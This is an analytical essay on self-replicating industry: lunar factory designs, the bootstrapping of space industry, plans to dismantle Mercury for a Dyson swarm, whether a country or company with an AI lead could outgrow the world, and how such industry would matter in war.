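Self-replicating industry would probably start on the Moon, where people could still control the machines from Earth. It could then spread to the asteroids or Mercury and build solar collectors around the Sun. The Sun gives off about three billion times as much energy as the Earth absorbs, enough for industry's energy use to double another 31 times. Published plans suggest that machines could capture much of this energy within decades. But the plans omit a lot of the equipment, and the best-known one would produce enough waste heat to vaporise its mines. A slower version could still grow far larger than all industry on Earth.

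### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 NASA study proposed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne seed and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. It estimated the mass of each part.

| Part of the seed | Mass in tonnes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | Extracts elements from lunar soil |
| Solar canopy | 22 | Generates electricity |
| Paving robots | 12 | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor |
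| Assembly, storage and transport | 6.1–7.2 | Put parts together and repair machines |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Dig and haul soil |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | Casts and cuts parts |
| Central computer | 2.2 | Controls the factory |
| Radio beacons | 1 | Help robots find their position |
| Total | 63–146 | |

The mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry the soil to the chemical plant. There an electric field would sort the minerals, and hydrofluoric acid would help extract the metals. Other machines would cast the metals and molten basalt in moulds, finish the parts with lasers and assemble them at the factory's edge. Waste would fill the inner side of the pit, and the paving robots could then cover that ground to expand the disc.

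The team chose 100 tonnes partly because it was very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry to the Moon. They assumed from the start that the seed would make its own weight in one "working year", then estimated how much equipment that would take. The one-year replication time is therefore an assumption, and the study provides only rough evidence that a 100-tonne factory could achieve it. The team called the design a proof of principle and its numbers crude.

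In the study's growth table, a working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar nights. The seed spends the first working year unpacking. If every factory then builds its own copy, there are 16 factories after ten calendar years and 512 after twenty. Those 512 together make about 51,000 tonnes a year. The study also gives a much higher figure of a million tonnes a year after ten years, but that figure assumes that all the machines cooperate on one copy at a time, and the ten years are working years, which is about twenty calendar years.

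Energy use is very uncertain. The nominal design draws 1.7 megawatts, or about 540 megajoules for each kilogram of new machinery, but the estimates for its parts add up to anywhere from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Nearly all of that range comes from the chemistry.

Lunar soil is 41% oxygen, 20% silicon, 13% iron and 7% aluminium by weight, but it contains only 104 parts per million of carbon and 14 of copper. Even if a plant recovered 93% of the copper, as the team assumed, it would have to process 75 tonnes of soil to produce one kilogram. The factory would therefore use aluminium wire, insulated with spun basalt. Hydrogen and fluorine are also scarce, so the chemical plant would have to recycle almost all of its acid.

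### Starting with less than a full factory

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, proposed landing much less equipment. Their first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes and can't copy itself. It makes a cruder set from poor alloys, and each later generation makes a better one until the industry needs nothing from Earth.

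| Generation | Weight compared with similar machines from Earth | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Machines arrive complete |
| 2 | 2.5 times | Arrive in finished boxes |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 90% local, with chips from Earth |
| 4 | Same | 95% local, and the first chipmaking machines |
| 5 | Same | 99% local, including chips |
| 6 | Same | All local |

An intermediate generation adds plastics, rubber and simple electronic components. Carbon for the plastics would come from ice near the Moon's poles. Scientists had not yet found this ice when the NASA team wrote.

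The whole process takes about 20 years and needs between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth. In the 41-tonne case, the machines work at full speed. More of them are built before the Moon can make its own electronics, so the industry has to import more. It ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots. In the 12-tonne case, the machines work at half speed and the industry stays near 100 tonnes until it can supply itself. It ends with 156 tonnes and 60 robots.

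Putting the equipment for the 12-tonne plan into low Earth orbit would cost about half a billion dollars, assuming a launch price of $10,000 per kilogram and four kilograms in orbit for every one that lands. On the same assumptions, launching NASA's 100-tonne seed would cost $4 billion. Neither sum includes developing the machines or paying the people who would steer them from Earth in the early years.

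Metzger and colleagues varied their assumptions and found that manufacturing speed mattered most. They assumed each 3D printer could make half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At that speed, each generation of machines might have to work for ten years to make the next.

More printers would help only up to a point, because the industry has to make the printers too. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour, and has power 70% of the time, takes about six months to print its own weight. (The paper gives three months, which doesn't fit its own figures.) If the copy weighs 2.5 times as much because the alloys are poor, printing it takes 15 months, during which the printer can make nothing else. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds instead and casting most parts in iron or aluminium, which is much faster.

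Assumptions about sunlight and assembly speed also made a large difference. Some peaks near the poles get enough sunlight to run the machines 70% of the time. At sites where they could run only 40% of the time, the industry would end up less than a tenth as large. If robots took three times as long to assemble things, the mass launched would rise from 41 tonnes to 83, unless each generation had more time.

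The model is least convincing on chips. The percentages in the table are targets that Metzger and colleagues set, and they didn't work out what equipment a lunar chip factory would need. They expect that robots will eventually build chipmaking machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Given how long it takes to set up a chip factory on Earth, this seems very optimistic for the fourth generation of a new industry. They also calculated that if the Moon made everything except chips, the weight of imported chips would grow exponentially, and launching them would become too expensive within a few decades.

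Once the Moon could supply itself, six ships would take 72 tonnes of machines to the asteroid belt. Each ship weighs 20 tonnes empty and carries 12, so the fleet weighs 192 tonnes without propellant. Reaching the dwarf planet Ceres takes a total change in speed of 9.5 kilometres a second. The rocket equation gives

propellant = 192 × (*e*^(9.5/4.46) − 1) ≈ 1,400 tonnes,

where 4.46 kilometres a second is the speed of the exhaust from a hydrogen-oxygen engine. This is only about 3% of the gases and liquids that the lunar industry would have produced by then.

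Metzger and colleagues expect the industry to triple every year after that and to use more energy than the United States within 11 years. They give little reason to think a system spread across the asteroid belt could keep up that pace. Sunlight is seven to eight times weaker at Ceres than at the Moon, so each machine there would need a much larger solar array.

### Motors and electronics from lunar soil

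Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on the parts that are hardest for a replicator to make. He hopes to print both motors and electronics from a few lunar materials. A printer that could make both could also make drills, rovers, machine tools and more printers.

Ellery (2015), in *Progress Towards a Lunar Self-Replicating Machine*, described several prototype motors. The main design has a layered iron core inside an insulating bobbin, with layered wiring around it. *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* reports that his group at one stage printed aluminium coils on plastic, but the magnetic field was weak. On the Moon, an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy and a ceramic made from melted soil would replace the aluminium and plastic. *Extraterrestrial 3D Printing & In-Situ Utilisation To Sidestep Launch Costs* reports that the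 group has printed motor cores, which is useful but well short of printing a whole motor from lunar soil.

Electronics have advanced less. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) concludes that making transistors on the Moon is not feasible and suggests vacuum tubes, which need simpler materials. An ordinary processor built from tubes would be too large, so the paper proposes printing a separate circuit for each task, as a small neural network. Ellery would also use the same few components for several purposes, such as using motors as flywheels to store energy.

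This would help with closure but greatly reduce computing power. A tube is far bigger than a transistor and uses more electricity, so a robot that relied on tubes would have to be simple or get its instructions by radio. Tubes may be enough to control a drill or a furnace, but are unlikely to be enough for the humanoid robots in Metzger and colleagues' plan.

*Are self replicating machines feasible* shows why full closure would be so valuable. If landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million, a one-tonne seed costs $2 billion to land. Making a thousand copies lowers the landing cost to $2,000 per kilogram of machinery, and making a million lowers it to $2, but only if the copies need no imports. If 5% of each copy's mass came from Earth, landing those imports would cost $100,000 per kilogram of finished machine, however many copies were made. At 99.9% closure, it would still cost $2,000.

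### Turning Mercury into solar collectors

The largest proposal is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how quickly machines could build one by taking Mercury apart. The machines would mine the planet, launch the material and turn it into collectors, which would beam power back for more mining. The paper makes five assumptions.

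- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch.
- The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the power lifts material off the planet, which takes nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- It takes five years to turn material into a collector and put it into orbit.
- Half of Mercury is suitable material.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of the planet's orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. A layer of solid iron with that mass would be half a millimetre thick.

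Armstrong and Sandberg found that the machines would finish in 31 years and 85 days and would do most of the mining in the last four. The five years in their assumptions is a delay, not a doubling time. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector delivers about 3,000 watts. A tenth of that lifts about a tonne of material a year, and half of that tonne is enough for about 135 square metres of new collector. If new collectors started work at once, their number would double in about two days. With a five-year wait, the growth rate *g* satisfies

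*g* = 135 × *e*^(−5*g*),

which gives a rate of 0.98 a year and a doubling time of about eight and a half months.

As Armstrong explained in *The far future of intelligent life*, nothing seems to happen for the first five years, because the first collectors are still on their way. Power then rises in steps as each generation starts work, and the steps gradually merge into smooth exponential growth. In the last four years the industry doubles between five and six times, so about 98% of the mining falls in that period. (These rounded figures give a total of about 35 years, which is close enough to 31 for a calculation this speculative.)

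The waiting time matters much more than efficiency.

| Time to build and place a collector | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 months |
| 5 years | 8.5 months |
| 10 years | 15 months |
| 5 years, with a tenth of the efficiency | 13.5 months |

The size of the seed matters even less. Growing from a billion kilograms of machinery to the mass of Mercury takes about 48 doublings, which is four years if each takes a month and 48 years if each takes a year. Starting with NASA's 100-tonne seed, ten thousand times smaller, adds only 13 doublings. A swarm with thinner collectors would need fewer. Armstrong and Sandberg think the collectors would most likely be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film alone would weigh 500 times less than their calculation allows for, so it would take nine fewer doublings, and Ceres could supply enough material.

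However, the calculation treats energy as the only limit on the work and leaves out the mining machines, refineries and launchers that the industry would also have to build. If that equipment made its own weight in a year, as in NASA's design, the industry would take at least about eight months to double, even if the collectors took no time to build.

### Heat

Waste heat is a much bigger problem for the Mercury plan. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, lifting a kilogram takes nine megajoules, and another 81 go into processing or are lost. Some of the 81 would break chemical bonds, but most would turn into heat. If it all stayed on Mercury during the plan's last four years, the surface would have to reach nearly 15,000°C to radiate it away, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun and too hot for any mine to operate. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling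 the planet's core but set no limit on waste heat.

A cooler surface radiates far less heat. At about 730°C, already too hot for most machinery, Mercury's entire surface could radiate away the heat from mining about 50 million tonnes a second. At that rate, dismantling the planet would take more than 100,000 years.

Machines could reduce the problem by processing most of the material in orbit, where radiators have more room, and by launching the rock while it is hot. Rock heated by 1,000 degrees carries away about a megajoule per kilogram, so this would work if the machines on the surface produced less waste heat than that per kilogram. But the launchers would have to be about 90% efficient, and almost all the processing would have to happen elsewhere.

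The heat limit is much less of an obstacle to a partial swarm. If machines worked on only 1% of Mercury's surface and heated it to 730°C, then by the same figures they would launch enough material each year to build collectors delivering about 350,000 times the power people now use. Growth would no longer be exponential once they reached that limit. The swarm would capture only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, but it would still be far larger than any energy system that could fit on the Earth.

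### Travel, lifting and scarce elements

The heat problem is much smaller on asteroids because machines could work on many of them at once. Lifting material also takes less energy. Escaping from Ceres takes about 0.13 megajoules per kilogram, about 1/70 of the energy needed on Mercury. Even on Mercury, lifting doesn't slow growth much. If Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions are right, a collector takes under three days to collect as much energy as it took to lift and process its material.

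Distance matters more in the asteroid belt. A fuel-efficient flight from Earth's orbit around the Sun to Ceres takes about 15 months. An industry that would otherwise double every month would double only about every six months if every new part spent 15 months in transit before starting work. A factory that found everything it needed on one asteroid would avoid this delay. Metzger and colleagues doubt that many factories could do this, because metals are mostly in the asteroid belt, while water and other volatile materials are mostly farther out, so they expect regular shipments between regions.

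Scarce elements would limit the largest projects. If each square metre of a full swarm needed one gram of some element, the swarm would use 42 billion billion kilograms of it. Even if the machines recovered every gram, Mercury would have to contain at least 128 parts per million of that element. Lunar soil contains copper at only a ninth of that concentration. Collectors made of iron mirrors and simple heat engines could mostly avoid scarce elements, but the computers and radio equipment that controlled them probably couldn't.

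### Probes to other stars

A machine that could replicate from asteroid material could in principle do so around another star. Armstrong and Sandberg describe Robert Freitas's 1980 design for a fusion-powered probe carrying a 500-tonne replicator. The probe would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it collects fuel slowly. Even so, replication would take much less time than crossing the galaxy. Making one probe for each of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars would take 38 doublings, or 19,000 years, while crossing the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take about a million years.

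The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that a civilisation with self-replicating probes could explore the whole galaxy within about 300 million years. Since none have turned up here, he concluded that there are no other intelligent beings in the galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that any sensible civilisation would refuse to build them, because the copies might multiply until they had consumed the galaxy. Their reply concerns motives, so it doesn't show that the probes are impossible, and it explains their absence only if every civilisation able to build them is sensible.

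Armstrong and Sandberg went further and proposed sending probes directly to other galaxies. They calculated that a Dyson swarm could collect enough energy in six hours to launch fusion-powered probes to every reachable galaxy. This assumes a 30-gram replicator, a mass they chose partly by comparison with an acorn. With a 500-tonne replicator, collecting the energy would take 11,400 years.

Recent designs are more modest. In *Near-Term Self-Replicating Probes* (2020), Borgue and Hein proposed a small probe that would copy about 70% of its own mass and carry chips and other complex parts from Earth. The number of these parts on board would limit how many copies it could make.

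### How far the work has got

As of late 2026, nobody is known to have made a machine part in space from lunar or asteroid material. Japan's Hayabusa2 probe brought back only about 5 grams of material from an asteroid, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back about 120 grams from another. Private companies have raised tens of millions of dollars for asteroid mining. One of them, AstroForge, lost contact with its first deep-space probe soon after launch in 2025.

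Processing has advanced slightly further. Metzger and colleagues describe field tests in 2008 and 2010 in which their team and others ran prototype plants on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, to make oxygen from lunar-type soil. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on a NASA rover made about 120 grams of oxygen from Martian air. A NASA drill for finding ice reached the Moon in March 2025, but its lander fell on its side and the drill couldn't dig.

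Astronauts on the International Space Station have been 3D-printing plastic parts since 2014 and metal parts since 2024, all from material brought from Earth.

The 1980 NASA team proposed four stages of development, which they wanted to start on Earth. In the first, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy does the same. In the second, it also assembles other useful products. In the third, it makes all the parts from metal bars and sheets, including the parts of the machines that make them. In the fourth, it starts from soil and ore. More than four decades later, robots that assemble copies of themselves from ready-made modules are still at about the first stage.

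## Could one country outgrow all the others?

A country could outgrow all the others combined if its growth kept speeding up as it got bigger and it stopped its technology from spreading. It could also pull ahead by reinvesting more than its rivals. Fast growth alone isn't enough, because if every country's industry doubles at the same steady pace, their relative sizes never change.

### What a head start is worth

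Suppose two equal countries automate their industry in the same way, but one starts a year earlier. If industry doubles every year, the leader is twice as large by the time the follower starts, and it stays twice as large. If industry doubles every month, the leader is 2^12, or about 4,000, times as large. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a year's lead would make it only about 3% larger.

The lead disappears if both countries eventually reach the same maximum size. Suppose each can grow a thousandfold before it runs out of energy, each doubles every month, and the follower starts a year after the leader. The leader reaches the limit in ten months, before the follower has started, and the follower catches up a year later. However fast the leader grows, it can never be more than a thousand times as large as the follower. On Earth the limit is probably a few hundred times, because Binder's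 thin solar panels could power eight to nine doublings.

A head start therefore makes the leader much larger than the follower for a limited period. The advantage lasts only if the leader uses that period to defeat the follower in a war or to take what the follower needs, such as land, ore or the resources of the solar system.

### When larger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country's economic lead could widen without conquest. Once machines do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more machine workers, which produce more output. Davidson thinks this would make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If each country's growth rate rises with its own output, the largest economy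 grows fastest and its lead widens.

In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output *Y*, so the amount added each year is proportional to its square:

d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², which gives *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start, and *k* sets the speed of growth. The table shows two economies whose output starts at 0.6 and 0.4, with *k* = 1.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
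|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15 | 1.1 | 93% |

The smaller economy follows the same path, always 0.83 units of time behind. That delay matters little at first, but much more once growth is fast enough for the larger economy to double many times within it. In Davidson's example, two countries grow at 3% a year, and the one that is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a point on the same path where output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

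The equation can describe only part of a country's growth, because it gives infinite output soon after time 1.6. It also assumes very strong acceleration, with the growth rate doubling whenever output doubles. In the middle case from Davidson's earlier work with Hadshar, the growth rate doubles only after three doublings of output. The larger economy's share would then be 74% once it had grown 25-fold, instead of the 93% shown in the table at time 1.6. Reaching 93% would take almost ten doublings of output, which is more than the Earth's land could power with those thin panels. In this case, the argument still supports a large majority on Earth, but not near-total dominance.

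### Trade

The calculation assumes that each economy grows only from its own output. If countries trade, they can use each other's machines and materials, so the calculation should treat a trading bloc as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading and the countries producing the other 75% formed a bloc, its share would fall to less than 5% by time 1.2 under the same equation.

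A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest this way. Davidson argues that one with a quarter probably couldn't reach half by bargaining, because it would lose more than the others if trade stopped. But a lead in AI might raise its share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US would produce more than 70% of the total. China would reach two thirds by the same calculation. The analogy is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far short of half.

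An alliance could start from a stronger position. By Davidson's rounded figures, the US, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. The bloc would lose this narrow majority if even Australia left.

Cutting off trade would also reduce a country's own output. If the US lost access to ASML's chipmaking machines, for example, it would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, a country would recover in about 19 months. If it doubled every week, recovery would take 11 days, so a government that wanted dominance might accept the loss. It could also separate its economy from the others gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate favourable terms.

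This assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. The other countries could still trade among themselves, so they might lose less. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it and the rest lost half of theirs, the two sides would then produce the same amount.

### Copying

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to his argument. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart or steal it. Japan and China both grew faster than the US for decades partly by adopting methods that others had developed. If a follower could copy everything immediately, its growth rate would depend on the whole world's technology. A country with 60% of output would then keep 60%, however fast the world economy grew.

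A leading country would find it difficult to stop rivals from copying its technology. Davidson points out that even a graph of results in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to build. Rivals can train their own AI on the answers of any model a company sells access to. A government would also find it nearly impossible to keep every robot or chip out of foreign hands.

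If the US led in AI, its own companies would help other countries grow too. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the US. An American AI company could earn a lot by telling German workers how to make better robots with German machines. The robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots and the government could tax them. If several AI companies competed for this business, the Germans might keep most of the profit.

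Each such sale makes both firms richer but also helps the rest of the world learn the technology. A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to ban many profitable sales, and its own people would be poorer for a time. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do this. He thinks it more likely that the US and its allies would extend their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

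Those controls have had mixed results. According to research firm Rhodium Group's 2026 analysis, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, they constrained China, but it responded by spreading cheap open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best available. China also has a "chokehold" on magnets, batteries and other supplies for robots. Each side can therefore restrict something the other needs, which makes it harder for either to grow alone.

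### Whether a coalition would hold

Countries in a winning bloc might worry that some of their partners would later form a smaller bloc and outgrow them. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could form a new bloc and outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

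He gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Democracies might trust each other more than they trust dictatorships, or AI might help countries make promises they couldn't break. A single country wouldn't face the problem in the same way, because its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

The followers could form a coalition too. If they produced more than half of world output between them and shared their technology, they could outgrow a leader that cut itself off. But they would have to stay united while the leader offered each of them a good deal to leave, and some would probably be tempted.

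Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know how hard that would be or whether any country would try, and he is unsure whether copying by other countries would keep a US-led bloc below 90% of world output.

### A small country with a lead of months

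Some forecasters think that very fast progress would make copying too slow to matter. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a short lead in AI could be enough to take over the world. He reasoned that a technological lead of about 30 years has been enough for one side to dominate another since the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of four months to three years should be enough if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster.

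Kokotajlo later corrected a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, even though the distance between them grows. But if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. Similarly, if the leader makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public research, faster progress brings the follower closer in time. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead under those conditions would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

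The correction matters less if one project makes most of the discoveries itself and keeps them secret. In a 2025 discussion of Davidson's post, Kokotajlo argued that even a country as small as Israel could then outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. At 100 times the normal pace, six months of progress would equal 50 years at the normal rate. Human engineers who took apart the leader's products would work at human speed, so each product would be obsolete before they understood it. Spying would also become harder once AI systems had replaced the people who knew the secrets.

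Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since the copier starts with more clues. He and Kokotajlo were making different assumptions about other countries' access to AI. Davidson assumed that they would have AI almost as good as the leader's, or could buy access to it. Kokotajlo assumed that they would be six months behind, which during very rapid progress could mean far weaker AI. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow, but he expected the others to catch up in AI once progress levelled off. If industry still had years of growth ahead at that point, they could recover.

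The dispute therefore depends partly on how fast industry could double. To match the rest of the world combined in six months, a country with 0.5% of world industry would need to grow about 200-fold, doubling every 24 days, even if no other country grew. If its industry doubled every four months instead, the fastest rate in Binder's central estimate for methods that already exist, it would grow less than threefold and reach about 1.4% of the world total.

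The small-country case thus depends on far better production technology arriving within a few months of the AI breakthrough. Kokotajlo thinks the chance is between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AI could develop something like self-replicating nanobots in under three months. He also expects the leader to sell software and drugs, buy the materials it needs, and use its advantage to slow its rivals.

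His example is less realistic than it first seems. He began by giving Israel 5% of the world's computing power and the US more than ten times as much, but then accepted that the US would probably catch up too quickly, so he had to assume that the US would need another six months whatever resources it had.

### A single company

A company would have less physical capital than most countries, but it could control its technology more tightly. Davidson describes a company that becomes the only supplier of the best AI and uses the profits to build replicating industry. He estimates the world's productive capital at $400 trillion, four times world GDP. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and had nine months before rivals developed similar AI, its capital would have to double every month:

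$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion.

If it doubled once a year, as in Davidson's earlier estimate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He originally bet against monthly doublings so soon after AGI, but later decided that the clock should start later, when rapid improvement in AI software ends, because rivals would then begin to match the company's AI. By then, the company would have had more time to experiment with robots and would have much better AI to design them.

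Its capital also wouldn't have to double every month from the start. One reader calculated that an initial doubling time of about 2.4 months would be enough if growth accelerated as in the middle case above. After this discussion, Davidson found the scheme more plausible but would still bet against it.

The company would also need other firms to cooperate. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months for a rival AI company to make a better offer. Kokotajlo thought the AI company could buy ASML, hire its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that rebuilding ASML's production from its suppliers would take many months, and the company might not have that long. The company's government would also have strong reasons to stop it, since industry on that scale could quickly become military power.

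### The effect of saving

A country can pull ahead even if everyone has the same technology, because countries can choose how much of their output to reinvest. Suppose two equal economies could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. One does so, and the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. After *t* years the first is larger by a factor of

*e*^((0.8 − 0.4)*t*).

The faster-growing economy is 2.2 times the size of the other after two years, 7.4 times after five and about 55 times after ten. This ratio grows exponentially even though each economy's growth rate stays constant. An economy that started at half the size of its rival could catch up in 21 months by reinvesting everything while the rival reinvested half.

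The sacrifice could be short, because after two years the first economy could consume a quarter of its output and still consume more than the second. In practice, no country could reinvest everything at the start, because people have to eat, but the share they need would fall quickly as output grew. High saving also has limited value near a ceiling, because a country that gets there first loses its lead when the other arrives, unless it has taken something the other needs.

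### Whether authoritarian states have an edge

Authoritarian governments can hold down consumption and push resources into industry with less opposition. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 Forethought podcast, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still become the dominant industrial power. This could happen if the technology spread quickly and the losing state built factories faster than the winner.

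Some historical evidence supports the idea. *Regimes and industrialization*, which covers most countries over 200 years, finds that industrialisation is one of the few areas in which autocracies may have a significant advantage. It attributes this to their different supporters, security concerns and policy tools, which give them more reason and more ability to build heavy industry. China is also deploying industrial robots at nearly nine times the US rate, according to Futurism, which cites Stanford University's 2026 report on AI.

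But a country can build more heavy industry without growing faster. Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2019 that countries that became democracies had GDP about 20% higher after 25 years than they would otherwise have had. Both findings come from economies that depended on human workers, who need education and can strike or emigrate, so neither is strong evidence about an economy run by machines.

High investment also helps only if the investments are good. Slides from the National Defense University, a US military college, describe China as combining high investment with low rates of return. In the example above, an economy that reinvested everything but wasted half on the wrong factories would grow no faster than one that reinvested half and spent it well.

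AI might help a government plan better, though one listener to the Forethought podcast doubted that it could replace prices completely. AI could work out how much steel a chair needs, but it would have more difficulty learning how much each person wants the chair. That difficulty matters less in an economy that mostly makes machines for its own factories than in one that serves consumers.

Democracies could also choose to save more. Binder's argument that competition makes slow growth unstable applies to them too, since a government that saw a rival pulling ahead could subsidise investment or tax consumption. If economies were doubling every year, it would have to act quickly. A country that grew at 0.4 a year for three years while its rival grew at 0.8 would end up less than a third of the rival's size, and matching the rival's savings rate after that would only stop the gap from widening.

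## What could self-replicating industry do in a war?

In a war, self-replicating industry would mainly be useful for making ordinary weapons in huge numbers and quickly replacing losses. But higher output wouldn't guarantee victory. A much weaker country could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and rivals would have a reason to strike before the factories had multiplied. Replicators could also be used as weapons if someone built machines that copied themselves in the wild by consuming living things, but this danger is far more speculative because nobody has made such a machine.

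### Production against losses

If an industry doubles every year and an enemy destroys half of it every year, it doesn't grow at all. In general, if a share *f* survives each year and the industry would otherwise double every *T* years, its size changes each year by a factor of

*f* × 2^(1/*T*).

An industry that could double in six months would still double every year if a war destroyed half of it annually. With the same losses, an industry that needed two years to double would shrink by about 30% a year.

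Losing weapons is less serious than losing factories. Suppose a country makes a million drones a year, and each year the enemy destroys half of the country's drones, both old and new. Its stock levels off at a million. But if production doubles every year, the stock eventually doubles every year too, despite the same rate of loss. An enemy that can reach the drones but not the factories will fall further behind.

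A government also has to choose between making weapons and making more factories. Suppose two countries have equal industries, and each can spend a year either doubling its industry or making one unit of weapons. The first makes only weapons. The second builds only factories for three years, which makes its industry eight times as large, and then makes only weapons. About five months later it has made more weapons in total than the first country, but it went three years without making any.

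Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy would need no workers to build its weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A country with a small population could then field more firepower than a populous one. Governments would also depend less on their citizens as soldiers and taxpayers, so citizens might find it harder to restrain a government that wanted a war.

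### What numbers are worth in battle

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of how numbers affect a battle. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, describes a fight between *R* red units and *G* green ones, in which every unit can fire at the enemy. Each red unit destroys *r* green units per hour, and each green unit destroys *g* red ones:

d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*.

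It follows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant throughout the battle. Red wins if this quantity is positive, and green wins if it is negative. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, hence the name Lanchester's square law. The numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also has more units that the enemy must destroy.

For example, suppose 200 red units fight 100 green units that are three times as effective. Red's strength is 200², or 40,000, and green's is 3 × 100², or 30,000. Red wins with 100 units left. But if green can fight two groups of 100 reds one after the other, it beats both and has 58 units left.

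If industry doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start could make four times as many weapons as its rival. Under the square law, it would then match the rival even if each of its weapons were only a sixteenth as effective.

The evidence for this law from real battles is mixed. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima that found the square law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data. But two other versions of Lanchester's model accounted for 90% and 94%, so the good fit is weak evidence for the square law over the others. None of the basic versions fits the 1943 tank battle of Kursk.

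MacKay expects a poor fit because battles with good daily records were probably a series of small engagements. He also reports that an analysis of many battles implies an exponent of 0.7 instead of 2. In that case, four times as many weapons would make up for only a 2.6-fold disadvantage in effectiveness. A large force may also be unable to use its numbers if the enemy is hard to find, and its extra units then mostly give the enemy more targets.

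### Evidence from past and present wars

The Second World War is the usual example of industry deciding a war. The United States alone built about 300,000 military aircraft, more than Germany and Japan combined. But the Allies also had more people and more oil, so their victory doesn't show how much the factories contributed. Wars between leading powers are too rare for statistical tests, as Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) note about their own theory in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*.

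In other wars, the side with much more industry gave up. France withdrew from Indochina in 1954 even though its opponents had lost about three soldiers for every one it lost, and the United States later failed to defeat North Vietnam. Governments might fight longer if they were losing machines instead of people, which would help the larger producer, but no war has yet tested this.

The war in Ukraine offers more recent evidence on mass production. By one Ukrainian estimate, the country made 4 million small drones that pilots steer by video in 2025, and China could make 4 billion a year. The figure for China is a guess about capacity, and is ten doublings above Ukraine's output. The front line still moved slowly in 2025, partly because Russia also mass-produced drones, and both sides used jammers, nets and shotguns against them. Cheap mass production helped Ukraine keep fighting a larger country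 but gave neither side a quick victory.

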